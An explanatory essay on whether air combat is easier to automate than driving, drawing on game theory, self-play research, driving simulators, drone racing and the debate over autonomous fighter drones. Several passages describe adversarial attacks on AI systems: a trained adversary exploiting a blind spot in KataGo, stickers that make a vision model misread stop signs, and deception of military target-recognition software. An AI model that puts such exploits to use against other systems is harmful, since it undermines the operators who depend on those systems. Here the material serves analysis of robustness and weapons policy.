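The targets in the American missile tests could not fight back, as a real enemy would. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, still gives a reason to expect air combat to be easier to automate than driving, even though other road users want to avoid a crash. When two sides fight and one's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that no opponent can exploit, including one the program has never met. On the road, the right choice depends on which customs the other drivers follow.

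### A guarantee against any opponent

A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every such game has a best guaranteed result, provided that it has two players and each has a finite number of options. The players may need mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. In the version of the theorem in the University of Notre Dame's *Optimal Mixed Strategy for Zero-Sum Games*, every game has a value, v. The first player has a mixed strategy that earns at least v on average whatever the second player does, and the second has one that holds the first to at most v. If p and q are the two players' mixed strategies and E(p, q) is the first player's average result, then:

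max over p of min over q of E(p, q) = min over q of max over p of E(p, q) = v

Suppose one fighter is chasing another. The opponent is about to break left or right, and the pursuer has to commit to a turn before seeing which. With invented numbers, the pursuer's chance of getting a shot is:

| | Opponent breaks left | Opponent breaks right |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuer turns left | 80% | 20% |
| Pursuer turns right | 40% | 60% |

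The opponent escapes whenever the pursuer gets no shot, so any gain for one is a loss for the other. If the pursuer always turned right, an opponent who noticed would break left and cut the chance of a shot to 40 per cent. Always turning left is worse, because it guarantees only 20 per cent. Suppose instead that the pursuer turns left with probability p. The chance of a shot is then:

0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.4p, if the opponent breaks left

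0.2p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.4p, if the opponent breaks right

The first rises with p and the second falls, so the worse of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 1/4, where both are 0.5. A pursuer who randomly turns left a quarter of the time therefore gets a shot in half of all fights, even against an opponent who knows these probabilities. By the same method, an opponent who breaks left half the time limits the pursuer to a shot in half of all fights, so the value of the game is 0.5.

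An opponent's mistakes cannot push the result below that value. If the opponent flew straight on, the pursuer's chance would rise to 90 per cent either way. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this is why programs that have practised only against other programs still beat human experts at games such as Go. People play differently from the programs' training partners, but in a contest the differences are mostly errors that help the program.

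The value is the least a player can guarantee, and a player can sometimes do better. A lecturer at the University of Edinburgh (2026) asks students whether they would still play this way if they were convinced their opponent was an idiot. A pursuer facing someone who always breaks left could turn left every time and get a shot in 80 per cent of fights, but this would drop to 20 per cent if the opponent noticed and adapted.

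In self-play, a program learns by practising with copies of itself. If the training settles completely, it reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, point out that in a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium strategy carries von Neumann's guarantee. In principle, then, a dogfighting program does not need to know how human pilots fight. Falco learned in a simulator and still beat Banger, an experienced F-16 pilot, 5–0.

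### Two cars at a narrow gap

Suppose two cars meet on a hill where parked vehicles leave room for only one. Each driver can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the driver who goes scores 2 and the one who waits scores 1. If both wait, each scores 0. If both go, they crash and each scores −100.

| | Descending car goes | Descending car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing car goes | −100 each | Climbing 2, descending 1 |
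| Climbing car waits | Climbing 1, descending 2 | 0 each |

This game is general-sum, since both drivers can gain or both can lose. It has two good outcomes, one where the climbing car goes first and one where the descending car does. Each is an equilibrium because, if everyone expects it, neither driver gains by doing anything else. Copies of a program that train together might settle on either rule. If they let the climbing car go first, and each car is equally likely to be climbing or descending, each car scores 1.5 on average.

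Then an engineer puts the program in a town where the descending car goes first. When the program's car is climbing, both cars go and crash. When it is descending, both wait. Its average score falls from 1.5 to −50, although it drives exactly as it did in training. Real drivers would usually see the danger and brake, so near misses and standoffs would be more common than crashes. The program can't work out the town's custom from the rules of the game, so it needs evidence about the people there.

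Planning for the worst case worked well for the pursuer but is almost useless here. The strategy with the highest guaranteed score is to wait 102 times out of 103, and that score is only about 0.02. Two cars following this strategy would get stuck in 98 per cent of their meetings.

Lerer and Peysakhovich saw incompatible customs emerge in a simple traffic simulation. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning a point for each destination they reached and losing five for hitting another agent. In some of the 20 training runs the agents learned to keep left, and in others to keep right. An agent from one kind of run did badly when placed among nine from the other. Twenty observations of the existing traffic, two for each agent, were enough to guide new training towards the local custom, but far too few to teach an agent to drive by imitation alone.

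### Robots that freeze

In 2010 the roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described how a robot that plans cautiously among people stops or makes needless manoeuvres once its surroundings become complex enough. This happens because its planner rates every path forward as unsafe. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this the "freezing robot problem".

Suppose each of ten people has an 80 per cent chance of staying out of the robot's way. If they move independently, the chance that the path stays clear is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent, so the robot stays where it is. People walk through such crowds all the time because they make room for one another, which the calculation leaves out.

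Trautman and Krause concluded that the problem had little to do with individual predictions or the uncertainty in them, according to the abstract that fish60 (2010) posted in *Lab Meeting November 15, 2010*. This suggests that predicting each person's path more accurately would not solve it. They proposed predicting everyone's movements together, including the robot's, so that the plan allows for people stepping aside. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this approach in a study of 488 runs among real pedestrians.

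Expecting people to cooperate is also dangerous, because some will not make room. A driverless car blocks the road if it assumes too little cooperation and pushes in if it assumes too much. The right amount varies between places, and probably between a quiet street and a busy junction in the same city.

### Learning to cooperate with copies of oneself

Carroll and colleagues tested how well self-play prepares a program to work with people. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points, so neither can gain at the other's expense, as a player would in a zero-sum game.

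The researchers built five kitchens and recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each. From some of the recordings they trained a crude imitation of a human player, then trained one program to cook alongside it. Two other kinds of program trained without any human play, one with copies of itself and the other with a small population of programs. Both did extremely well when paired with programs like themselves and much worse with a second human imitation, built from the remaining recordings.

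They then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of program in all five kitchens. The program trained with the human imitation scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) but smaller than in the simulations, perhaps because people learned to work around their partners' habits.

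One kitchen reproduces the problem of the narrow gap almost exactly. Its cooks have to circle a counter, and for any given part of the job the self-play programs usually moved as if everyone went the same way around, either clockwise or anticlockwise. People had no fixed preference, so the programs kept bumping into them until the people gave way.

These results do not prove that a program needs human data. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that their imitation player behaved more erratically than a trained program, so it might have helped just by exposing its partner to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but later work gives the idea some support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a program trained with partners that deliberately follow different conventions. In the circular kitchen, people paired with this program scored higher on average than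 people paired with a human expert. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports that a program trained with varied kitchens as well as varied partners cooperated better than earlier methods in tests with 73 people.

Training with a variety of partners helps only if their preferences include the ones people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added tomatoes to the game, although tomato soup took more work than onion soup for no extra reward. A program trained with a range of efficient partners had never played with one that preferred tomatoes, and it spoiled the soup of a person who did. Drivers also have preferences that no efficient program would have, such as waving others through when they have priority themselves.

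### Driving learned without human examples

The best evidence that human data isn't necessary comes from driving itself. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving program at Apple without showing it any human driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran tens of thousands of small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A single neural network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. The network covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one eight-processor machine.

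The researchers rewarded each road user for reaching its destination and keeping to its lane, and penalised it for collisions, harsh braking and running red lights. They varied the size of these rewards and penalties at random, so some simulated drivers were cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Because no driver could detect another's settings or destination, the network had to learn to cope with all these kinds of driver. The later kitchen experiments used the same remedy on a far smaller scale.

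They then tested the program on three standard benchmarks without further training, and it beat programs built specially for each one. On the benchmark based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. Most of the others happened because a simulated car swerved into it or because the scene began with the vehicles already touching.

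The program drove for an average of 17.5 years, or three million kilometres, between incidents, more than three times as far as American drivers go between reported crashes. But the same network drove every vehicle in that test, and the researchers had set them all to put safety first. The figure therefore measures how well the program drives among copies of itself, and judging by the narrow-gap game, that is where it should do best.

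The benchmarks are a fairer test, though they did not include people who could react either. In two of them, the other cars followed variants of a formula that keeps a safe gap from the car ahead, and on the Waymo benchmark they also followed the paths of real drivers. The program received the positions of nearby road users instead of having to find them in camera images. The maps and penalties used in training also reflected human conventions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) counts nine separately tuned terms in Gigaflow's reward.

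Programs trained by self-play can learn to drive against a traffic convention when the reward leaves it out. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar programs on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put one in a real car. They gave no reward for yielding at the lines where a side road meets a main road. In 63 staged meetings between two cars running the same program, the cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of the meetings the car on the main road gave way, contrary to the traffic rule. When the researchers hid the lines from the program, only one of the 63 results changed. The copies had learned a way of sharing junctions that ignored the lines, and a human driver on the main road would not know it.

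The program also got stuck on some benchmark routes because it tried to overtake while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time, and then neither moved. Sisask and colleagues concluded that the program relied too heavily on other drivers' cooperation. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and scored 29 or 30 points on the same benchmark, compared with Gigaflow's 93. A larger system might therefore avoid some of these faults, but it would probably not learn to obey a sign that made no difference to its reward.

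Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data would fix such problems. They first trained a small network to imitate human drivers, then trained a second one by self-play and penalised it for straying too far from the first. They tested the results on 10,000 recorded street scenes, in which one car followed the program and everyone else moved as recorded.

| Training | Human driving used | Scenes with a collision that was the program's fault |
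|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation only | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with imitation | 30 minutes | 0.7% |

Half an hour of human driving cut these collisions by two-thirds. Part of the gain may have come from slower driving rather than better knowledge of conventions, because the pure self-play program finished the scenes in a little over half the time. The recorded drivers also could not brake or give way, so the test exaggerates some dangers and leaves out negotiation. The improved program was still at fault in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of the 200 most difficult interactive scenes.

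Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses one of Gigaflow's limits by training programs to drive from camera images. The best program set a record on a benchmark with realistic images but completed only about half of each route on average. *DriveZero* (2026) found that self-play had no consistent advantage over training a single car among simulated traffic. PlusAI (2026), which develops software for self-driving trucks, says it combines self-play with data from real roads and uses a separate safety layer to check each planned path for collisions.

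These studies indicate that local conventions are a smaller obstacle than the narrow-gap game might suggest. A driving program does need information about them, but it can get much of it from the traffic code and a small sample of ordinary driving. The companies of the 2010s had the code and plenty of recorded driving, so conventions are unlikely to explain much of the delay in routine traffic. They matter more where the code gives no clear answer and few recordings exist, such as on a blocked street where each driver is waiting for a sign from the other.

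### How far the guarantee holds in the air

Von Neumann's guarantee applies only to the exact equilibrium strategy, which training only approximates. In the pursuit game, a program that turned left half the time instead of a quarter of the time would look nearly right, but an opponent who broke right every time would cut the program's chance of a shot from 50 to 40 per cent. In a complicated game, such errors can be much larger and very hard to find.

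Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a weakness in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by self-play and was far better than any human. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it was trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

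Even amateurs could beat the adversary at Go. It beat KataGo by luring the program into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that KataGo did not detect until too late. Looking further ahead helped only a little, and the adversary still won 72 per cent of the games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several other superhuman programs. Versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the weakness.

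Self-play is easier in Go than in dogfighting, because both players see the whole board and the rules never change. If a program as strong as KataGo had such a gap, dogfighting programs probably have them too. Falco's five wins do not rule this out, because Banger had only five fights in which to look for a weakness, while the Go adversary could practise against KataGo as often as the researchers liked. An enemy would need similar opportunities to practise, for example against software from a captured drone or a good copy of it. Any flaw found this way would affect every aircraft running the same program.

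Even an exact solution would hold only for the game the engineers modelled. Shinar, Siegel and Gold (1989), in *A medium range air combat game solution by a pilot advisory system*, studied a duel in which each side tries to reach a position from which its missile cannot miss. They noticed that a pilot who is losing can still fire from farther away. The missile may well miss, but the other pilot has to evade it and may lose the winning position. Firing therefore starts a different game, for which the original solution was not designed.

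The guarantee still holds when some information is hidden, as long as the game remains finite and zero-sum. But a strategy then has to specify what to do for everything the pilot might observe, which makes the solution much harder to compute. The solution also depends on correct assumptions about the enemy's sensors and weapons. India's pilots, for example, seem to have been wrong about the range of the enemy's missiles in 2025.

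Teammates raise the same difficulty that Carroll and colleagues found in the kitchen. A drone and the fighter pilot it accompanies share a goal, and each has to anticipate what the other will do. If the drone's software had practised only with copies of itself, then after a shot it might turn away in a direction the pilot did not expect. Human pilots avoid this by training together and agreeing in advance who does what. Software could follow the same agreements, but its designers would have to include them in the training, much as Gigaflow's designers included red lights.

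Enemies also share some interests. Neither side wants a mid-air collision or a missile that hits an airliner, and both may prefer going home to losing one aircraft each. When India and Pakistan fought in 2025, both had nuclear weapons and good reason to limit the fighting. Rewarding a program only for shooting down aircraft would leave out these shared interests. A pilot who turns towards a foreign aircraft near a border may be giving a warning or beginning an attack, and the other crew must be able to tell which.

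## Is air combat simpler? The arguments on each side

Most of the sky is empty, although borders and airliners complicate air combat. A one-on-one dogfight involves two aircraft, with plenty of room for most of the fight, whereas a driverless taxi in a city must track dozens of road users, some hidden behind parked vans. An aircraft also seldom needs to be positioned as exactly as a car, which may be in the wrong lane if it is a metre off.

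Engineers also know the physics of flight well enough to simulate it, so a program can practise far longer than a pilot. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Test Fighter Drone Against Human Pilot*, Steve Rogers, who led an Air Force Research Laboratory project to build an AI fighter, compares a very good pilot's couple of thousand hours with the "literally millions of hours of training time" an AI system could have. And because a duel is close to a zero-sum game, the program doesn't have to learn local customs.

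Countries have had automated air defences since at least the 1980s, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A US warship can switch to a mode that detects and shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for its crew. But Scharre added that militaries have rarely used these modes in combat. The targets are also unusually easy to identify, since very little except a missile flies fast and straight at a warship.

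Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, has suggested that dogfights may need only hand-written rules. Pilots learn dogfighting as a set of standard manoeuvres, and a programmer could write many of them down. NASA's practice opponent of the 1970s worked without machine learning. If Cummings is right, Falco's 5–0 win is better evidence that the task was orderly than that AI had become capable. However, rules about when to turn work only while the aircraft can track its enemy.

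### A weapon may miss, but a car must not crash

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that weapons are easier to automate than cars because armies can tolerate more failures. He wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and in 2015 he told diplomats in Geneva that such weapons were already feasible. He writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that a self-driving car must not make any mistakes, whereas a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is good enough for an army because it can always send three.

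In February 2023 Russell told Zeta Alpha, an AI company, that a weapon that works 50 to 60 per cent of the time is "considered pretty good", because armies in the Second World War fired at least a thousand bullets for every casualty. A self-driving car, he said, has to be 99.999999 per cent reliable. That June he told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that weapons designers had a "considerably easier" problem than designers of self-driving cars (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

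Russell did not say what his percentage for cars measures. If it is the chance of driving a mile without a fatal failure, it allows one such failure per 100 million miles, which is close to the death rate on American roads.

The comparison is less fair than it looks, because it compares a weapon's harmless failures with a car's harmful ones. A missile that misses an enemy is like a taxi that fails to complete its trip. Driverless taxi services can tolerate some failures of that kind too. Waymo's cars, for example, sometimes stop for remote assistance. A fatal crash is more like a weapon hitting a friendly aircraft or an airliner.

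Suppose a drone is tracking 100 aircraft, of which 10 are hostile and the rest are friendly or civilian. It correctly identifies 80 per cent of the hostile aircraft and misidentifies 2 per cent of the others as hostile. If it fires at every aircraft it classifies as hostile, it will fire at 8 hostile aircraft and, on average, 1.8 non-hostile ones, so nearly one in five of its targets will not be hostile. To reduce that to one in a hundred, it could misidentify no more than about one in 1,100 non-hostile aircraft. If only one of the 100 aircraft were hostile, as might happen near a border at the start of a crisis, the original drone would fire at non-hostile aircraft more than twice as often as at hostile ones.

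Sending three drones instead of one raises the chance of hitting the enemy, but it also raises the chance that at least one drone attacks the wrong target. If each drone has an 80 per cent chance of hitting the enemy, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.2 per cent. The real figure is probably lower, because all three run the same software and so are likely to fail in the same situations.

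Cost is another obstacle to sending three. Russell had in mind small, cheap drones that attack people, and he told the Lords that fighter aircraft raise different arguments. Three of the US Air Force's new drones cost about as much as one F-35A. According to a 2025 paper from the Australian air force's Air and Space Power Centre, building up large numbers will be hard until manufacturers find cheaper ways of working.

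Russell considered autonomous weapons easier to build than cars, but in his evidence to the Lords he attributed their slow arrival partly to fear of breaking the law. He argued that an officer who attacks a wedding by mistake may have acted in good faith, but one who launches a weapon known to be unable to tell civilians from fighters has deliberately used an indiscriminate weapon.

The reliability argument still works for some aircraft. An article on a US Air Force website suggests that a small dogfighting drone might be useful without weapons, because an enemy pilot who has to manoeuvre against it burns fuel and becomes vulnerable to other aircraft. Such a drone could lose most of its fights and still be worth sending, and it can't shoot down friendly aircraft. The argument also works better for an armed drone if a person with good information reliably identifies each target and the communications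 link keeps working.

### The case for "harder"

*Ready, Fire, Aim*, a 2025 critique of the US Air Force's plans, takes the opposite view. It argues that problems with perception, data and deception make it unrealistic to expect aircraft to fight on their own in the near term. The four officers who wrote it, S. Tucker Browne, Isaiah Harp, Michael Byrnes and Brent Maggard, describe themselves as test pilots with thousands of hours in remotely piloted aircraft and stealth fighters.

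The officers say that drones would not receive a clear picture of the battle, and that people who expect this misunderstand air combat. A pilot's displays may show a friend as an enemy, an enemy as a friend, or an aircraft where there is none. Pilots compare conflicting sources and judge which to believe. When they realise they do not understand the situation, they can look for more information or act to reduce the risk. The officers think extra drones with extra sensors would not help much unless the software could make sense of what the sensors detected.

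Data from real fights is scarce. The last two documented shootdowns of crewed fighters by American pilots were in 1999 and 2017. Much of the military's other data is secret, unlabelled or out of date. The officers argue that simulation can't fill the gap because it includes only what its builders already know about. They cite a program for detecting breast cancer whose accuracy fell from 93 to 70 per cent when researchers moved it to a hospital with different patients, lighting and photographic procedures.

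An enemy will also try to deceive the software. Researchers have used small stickers to make a program misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign, with over 90 per cent confidence. Others made programs misidentify military vehicles in radar images up to 64 per cent of the time, without knowing how the programs worked. The officers add that the three problems reinforce one another, because a program with poor perception and little training data is easier to fool and less likely to detect the deception.

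In one example, they wrongly say that amateur players beat the Go program KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games. KataGo did have a weakness, but a program that Wang and colleagues had trained to beat it won those games.

### From cars to aircraft

The officers use driverless cars to argue that money and effort will not solve these problems soon. Their inference runs roughly as follows:

1. Driving is a fairly orderly task, with mapped streets, predictable rules and millions of hours of recorded data.
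2. Companies have spent over 100 billion dollars on it since 2010, far more than any military spends on AI, and have still not successfully deployed fully autonomous cars.
3. Air combat is less orderly, has less data and includes an enemy.
4. The military should therefore not expect AI to master air combat soon.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had drawn a similar comparison on 4 June 2020, at an event about Rogers's project. The laboratory hoped to fly an autonomous aircraft against a crewed one in July 2021, and Shanahan expected it to struggle to meet that date. He said ten companies had spent 13 to 17 billion dollars over a decade without producing a Level 4 car, according to the BBC's *Combat drone to compete against piloted plane*.

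Shanahan's conclusion was milder than the officers'. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he called the car industry's work "a decade worth of experience" that the military should use. He was right to doubt the schedule, since the first publicised flight of this kind against a crewed fighter came in September 2023, under DARPA. But his claim that no Level 4 cars were on the roads was already doubtful, because Waymo had said months earlier that it was running driverless taxis near Phoenix.

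When *Ready, Fire, Aim* appeared in the summer of 2025, its second premise was false on any ordinary reading, because Waymo was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week. The article also listed Cruise, which General Motors had already disbanded, among the companies operating in mapped cities. The premise would hold if "fully autonomous" meant able to drive anywhere without remote help, which no company has achieved. But the Air Force's drones don't have to meet that standard either, because they fly chosen missions under a pilot's direction.

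The officers' own evidence also weakens the inference. They stress that society trusts some 16-year-olds to drive, as if a task that is easy for people should be easy for machines. Yet in the same passage they quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that in AI "the hard problems are easy, and the easy problems are hard". If Pinker is right, a teenager's ability to drive is weak evidence about whether driving is easier than dogfighting for a machine.

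The car companies' spending is also a poor guide to how hard air combat is to automate. Much of the money went on making cars safe enough to carry the public, and an air force that accepts losing some drones may not have to pay for as much reliability.

Waymo's success does not prove that air combat will be easy to automate, because Waymo had advantages that combat aircraft would lack. It mapped each city, practised on the streets it would serve and had remote staff to help its cars. Nobody can practise over an enemy's territory before a war, and Aerospace America rules out piloting combat aircraft remotely because even a brief break in the link could ruin the mission. A car can also usually stop when its software can't handle a situation, which an aircraft can't do in flight.

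No one seems to have published a reply to the article. Its advice was to buy only as many early drones as experiments required until realistic combat tests had shown that the software worked. The Air Force partly went against this advice in June 2026, when it ordered two types into production before either had fired a missile. Byrnes had once taken the other side, arguing in *Nightfall* (2014) for fighters flown by machines.

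### Which problems remain without the cars

The officers support their claims about perception partly with a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to track a lorry crossing the car's path. Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, and Waymo's record shows that other systems can perceive city streets well enough to drive on them. Evidence from cars therefore no longer supports the claim that machine perception in general is inadequate.

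There is better evidence that software can detect aircraft than that it can identify them. Radar-guided missiles have homed in on aircraft by themselves for decades, and both Centaur and Turkey's Kizilelma used onboard sensors in their 2025 tests. None of these cases required software to decide whether an aircraft was hostile. People also misidentify aircraft, as American pilots did over Iraq in 1994, so a fair test would compare the software's error rate with theirs, but no such comparison is public.

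The shortage of combat data is less serious than the officers suggest. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' program learned to drive well through self-play, without any recorded human driving, which is evidence against the officers' claim that algorithms can only regurgitate their training data. Human pilots also prepare for war without fighting one. But self-play can't give a program accurate information about the enemy's missiles, sensors and habits. Pilots rely on the same uncertain intelligence, though they may recognise that it is wrong sooner than a program would.

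The argument about deception depends least on how well driverless cars perform. Other drivers rarely try to make a taxi misread the road, so we could learn little from even a perfect driving record about how software copes with an enemy. People with very different aims agree that deception matters. Russell told the Lords that researchers had marked a toy turtle so that a program took it for a rifle. According to Fortune (2020), Will Roper, then in charge of buying the Air Force's technology, gave the risk of such deception as his reason for not yet building fully autonomous aircraft. Scharre argued more broadly that success in testing can't show how a system will interact with an enemy whose behaviour is unknown.

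Even so, the published attacks do not show how often deception would succeed in combat. An enemy would have to create the same effect from many kilometres away, because it cannot edit the image inside a drone's computer. Jamming and decoys also fooled human crews long before machine learning. The officers call the three problems "closer to insurmountable barriers than mere technical hurdles", but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that nobody has publicly shown a solution.

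The officers also doubt that a nearby pilot can make up for the software's weaknesses. If one pilot controls several drones, shooting down that pilot's fighter may put all the drones out of action. Each additional drone also makes the fighter a more tempting target.

### What drone racing shows about perception

Drone racing partly tests whether software can fly fast using only onboard sensors. Human racers steer small four-rotor drones through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. Programs had matched expert pilots before 2022, but only with almost perfect position data from cameras placed around the room. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, call that comparison unfair to the humans, for much the same reason that critics objected to Falco's supplied data.

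Their own program, Swift, used a camera and motion sensors on the drone. It raced three human champions in a hangar near Zurich in June 2022, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. The track had seven gates, and the humans had a week to practise on it. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. With so few races, its true chance of winning could have been between about 39 and 79 per cent, so the result shows that Swift could compete with the champions but not that it was better than them.

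Swift had several advantages over the human pilots. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, and it could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. Before the races, the researchers had also used tracking cameras on the same course to measure Swift's errors and correct its training. But the humans' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's, and a change in the lighting could make Swift fail. It had no information about its opponent, and four of its ten defeats came from collisions with the other drone.

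Later work removed some of this help. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that beat professional pilots in an arena with tracking equipment, but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without it. The organisers of a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned external positioning and allowed each drone one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe in *MonoRace* how their drone, from Delft University of Technology, beat three human champions in a knockout tournament, flying at up to 100 kilometres an hour. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), whose laboratory helped to develop the drone's AI, called it the first such victory in an international competition.

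In the semi-final, the drone completed two laps of an 11-gate course in under 17 seconds. None of its three human opponents recorded a finishing time against it. The two who finished other heats took between 19.7 and 24.1 seconds. The published results give no finishing time for the drone in the final, so its victory there does not clearly demonstrate its speed.

The Delft drone once completed the full course with half of its images corrupted. But it knew where the gates were supposed to be and that they were square, so it could use each glimpse of one to correct its estimate of its own position. An enemy fighter has no fixed position to check against. The drone could not detect other drones, and in a four-drone race it flew into one.

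It was also unreliable. The Delft team's most dependable program succeeded in 38 of 43 flights of about 23 seconds each, or roughly one failure every three minutes in the air, though most of the failures came from hardware or development problems. The faster program that won the time trial completed five of seven flights. A racing team can accept those odds to win a heat, and Russell says an army can accept them in a weapon. The team's simulator predicted lap times well but predicted crashes poorly, because it did not accurately model errors in the drone's vision. This supports the officers' warning about simulation, although the program did learn to fly in a simulator and then win in reality.

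*AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack* (Bunker and Bunker, 2026) calls the 2025 victory an overlooked "AlphaGo moment", a reference to the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, and says it has implications for war. The next championship, in January 2026, weakened the comparison. Minchan Kim, a human pilot, beat a different team's drone by five races to four after the drone hit a gate in the last race. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that the drones could not recover from crashes as Kim could, and that changes in lighting or disturbance from a nearby drone could disrupt them.

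Dajani also describes a race between four autonomous drones. Two hit gates almost at once, a third spiralled off course and only one finished. The organiser, A2RL, praised the "strong multi-agent planning" of the team that won its main multi-drone race, so the two accounts may concern different races. Either way, the drones were weak at dealing with one another, a skill that matters more in a dogfight than flying through gates.

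Racing is therefore evidence that software can, in some conditions, fly at the limit using its own sensors, but only weak evidence that it could keep track of an opponent trying to get behind it.

### Task by task

Whether air combat is simpler than driving depends on the kind of air combat, and on whether "simpler" means easier to learn in simulation, usable at lower reliability, or involving fewer kinds of situations. The conclusions about the last two tasks are less certain because public tests have covered little of what makes them difficult.

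| Task | Learning in simulation | Reliability needed before use | Kinds of situation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving | Works for ordinary traffic, but simulators miss rare events and sensor errors | Very high, because failures injure the public | Very many, mostly not designed to deceive | Hard, chiefly because of reliability and variety, but companies have achieved it in chosen cities with remote help |
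| Dogfight with supplied data | Easy: teams had winning programs within a year | Low in a simulator; higher in real jets, which may collide | Few: two known aircraft and known physics | Simpler than driving in all three senses, but no enemy would supply the data |
| Dogfight with onboard sensors | Manoeuvres are easy to simulate; losing and regaining sight of an opponent is harder | Moderate if the drone is expendable and someone has already identified the enemy | Fewer than in driving, but cloud, glare and decoys add to them | Probably simpler in reliability and variety, but not clearly easier to learn; no public test has settled it |
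| Beyond-visual-range combat | Hard, because designers have to guess the enemy's missiles, sensors and tactics | Low for hitting an enemy, very high for sparing friends and civilians | Many, and the enemy deliberately creates new ones | Not simpler overall; a person who identifies targets lowers the reliability the software needs, but does not solve the other two problems |

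## What the comparison implies for forecasting autonomy

People who predicted pilotless fighters rarely gave a date, so their forecasts are harder to score than those about cars. In his 2014 article *Nightfall*, Michael Byrnes, then an Air Force captain, imagined a drone called FQ-X that would evade an enemy aircraft's missiles, close to gun range and fire an explosive round into its engine. Byrnes estimated that two rounds would cost 20 dollars, and that one drone with a few hundred of them could destroy an entire fleet. He gave no date for this, writing only that the technology might be ready "next year or in 30 years".

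### Forecasts about pilotless fighters

Byrnes's best evidence was a 2008 experiment at MIT, in which small drones learned by trial and error to manoeuvre into a firing position. The flight path he reproduced was only a few metres long. He was right that the method had promise, since Falco beat an experienced pilot in a simulator six years after the article appeared. But he argued that dogfighting was the most demanding part of air combat, so a machine that mastered it would probably manage the simpler parts. On target recognition, he cited rapid progress in commercial image search and free software.

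In 2025 Byrnes co-wrote *Ready, Fire, Aim* with Browne and others, and it takes nearly the opposite position. It calls the prospect of aircraft fighting on their own in the near term "fantastical". It does not mention *Nightfall*, and the two articles do not strictly contradict each other, because *Nightfall* sets no date. The important change is in the reasoning. In 2014 Byrnes treated success at dogfighting as evidence about the rest of a fighter pilot's job, and the 2025 article warns the Air Force not to do that.

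*Nightfall* also rejected the idea that drones would serve as wingmen to crewed fighters, and questioned why any country would want another generation of fighters with pilots. So far the United States has chosen both drone wingmen and new crewed fighters. The Air Force's new drones are now officially the FQ-42A and FQ-44A (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*), names that happen to resemble Byrnes's FQ-X. But they are wingmen, and F-22 pilots will be the first to direct them (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). Boeing is building a new crewed fighter, the F-47, for the Air Force, and in September 2026 the Navy chose the company to build another (Losey, 2026, *F-47 Maker Boeing Tapped for Navy’s F/A-XX Sixth-Gen Fighter*).

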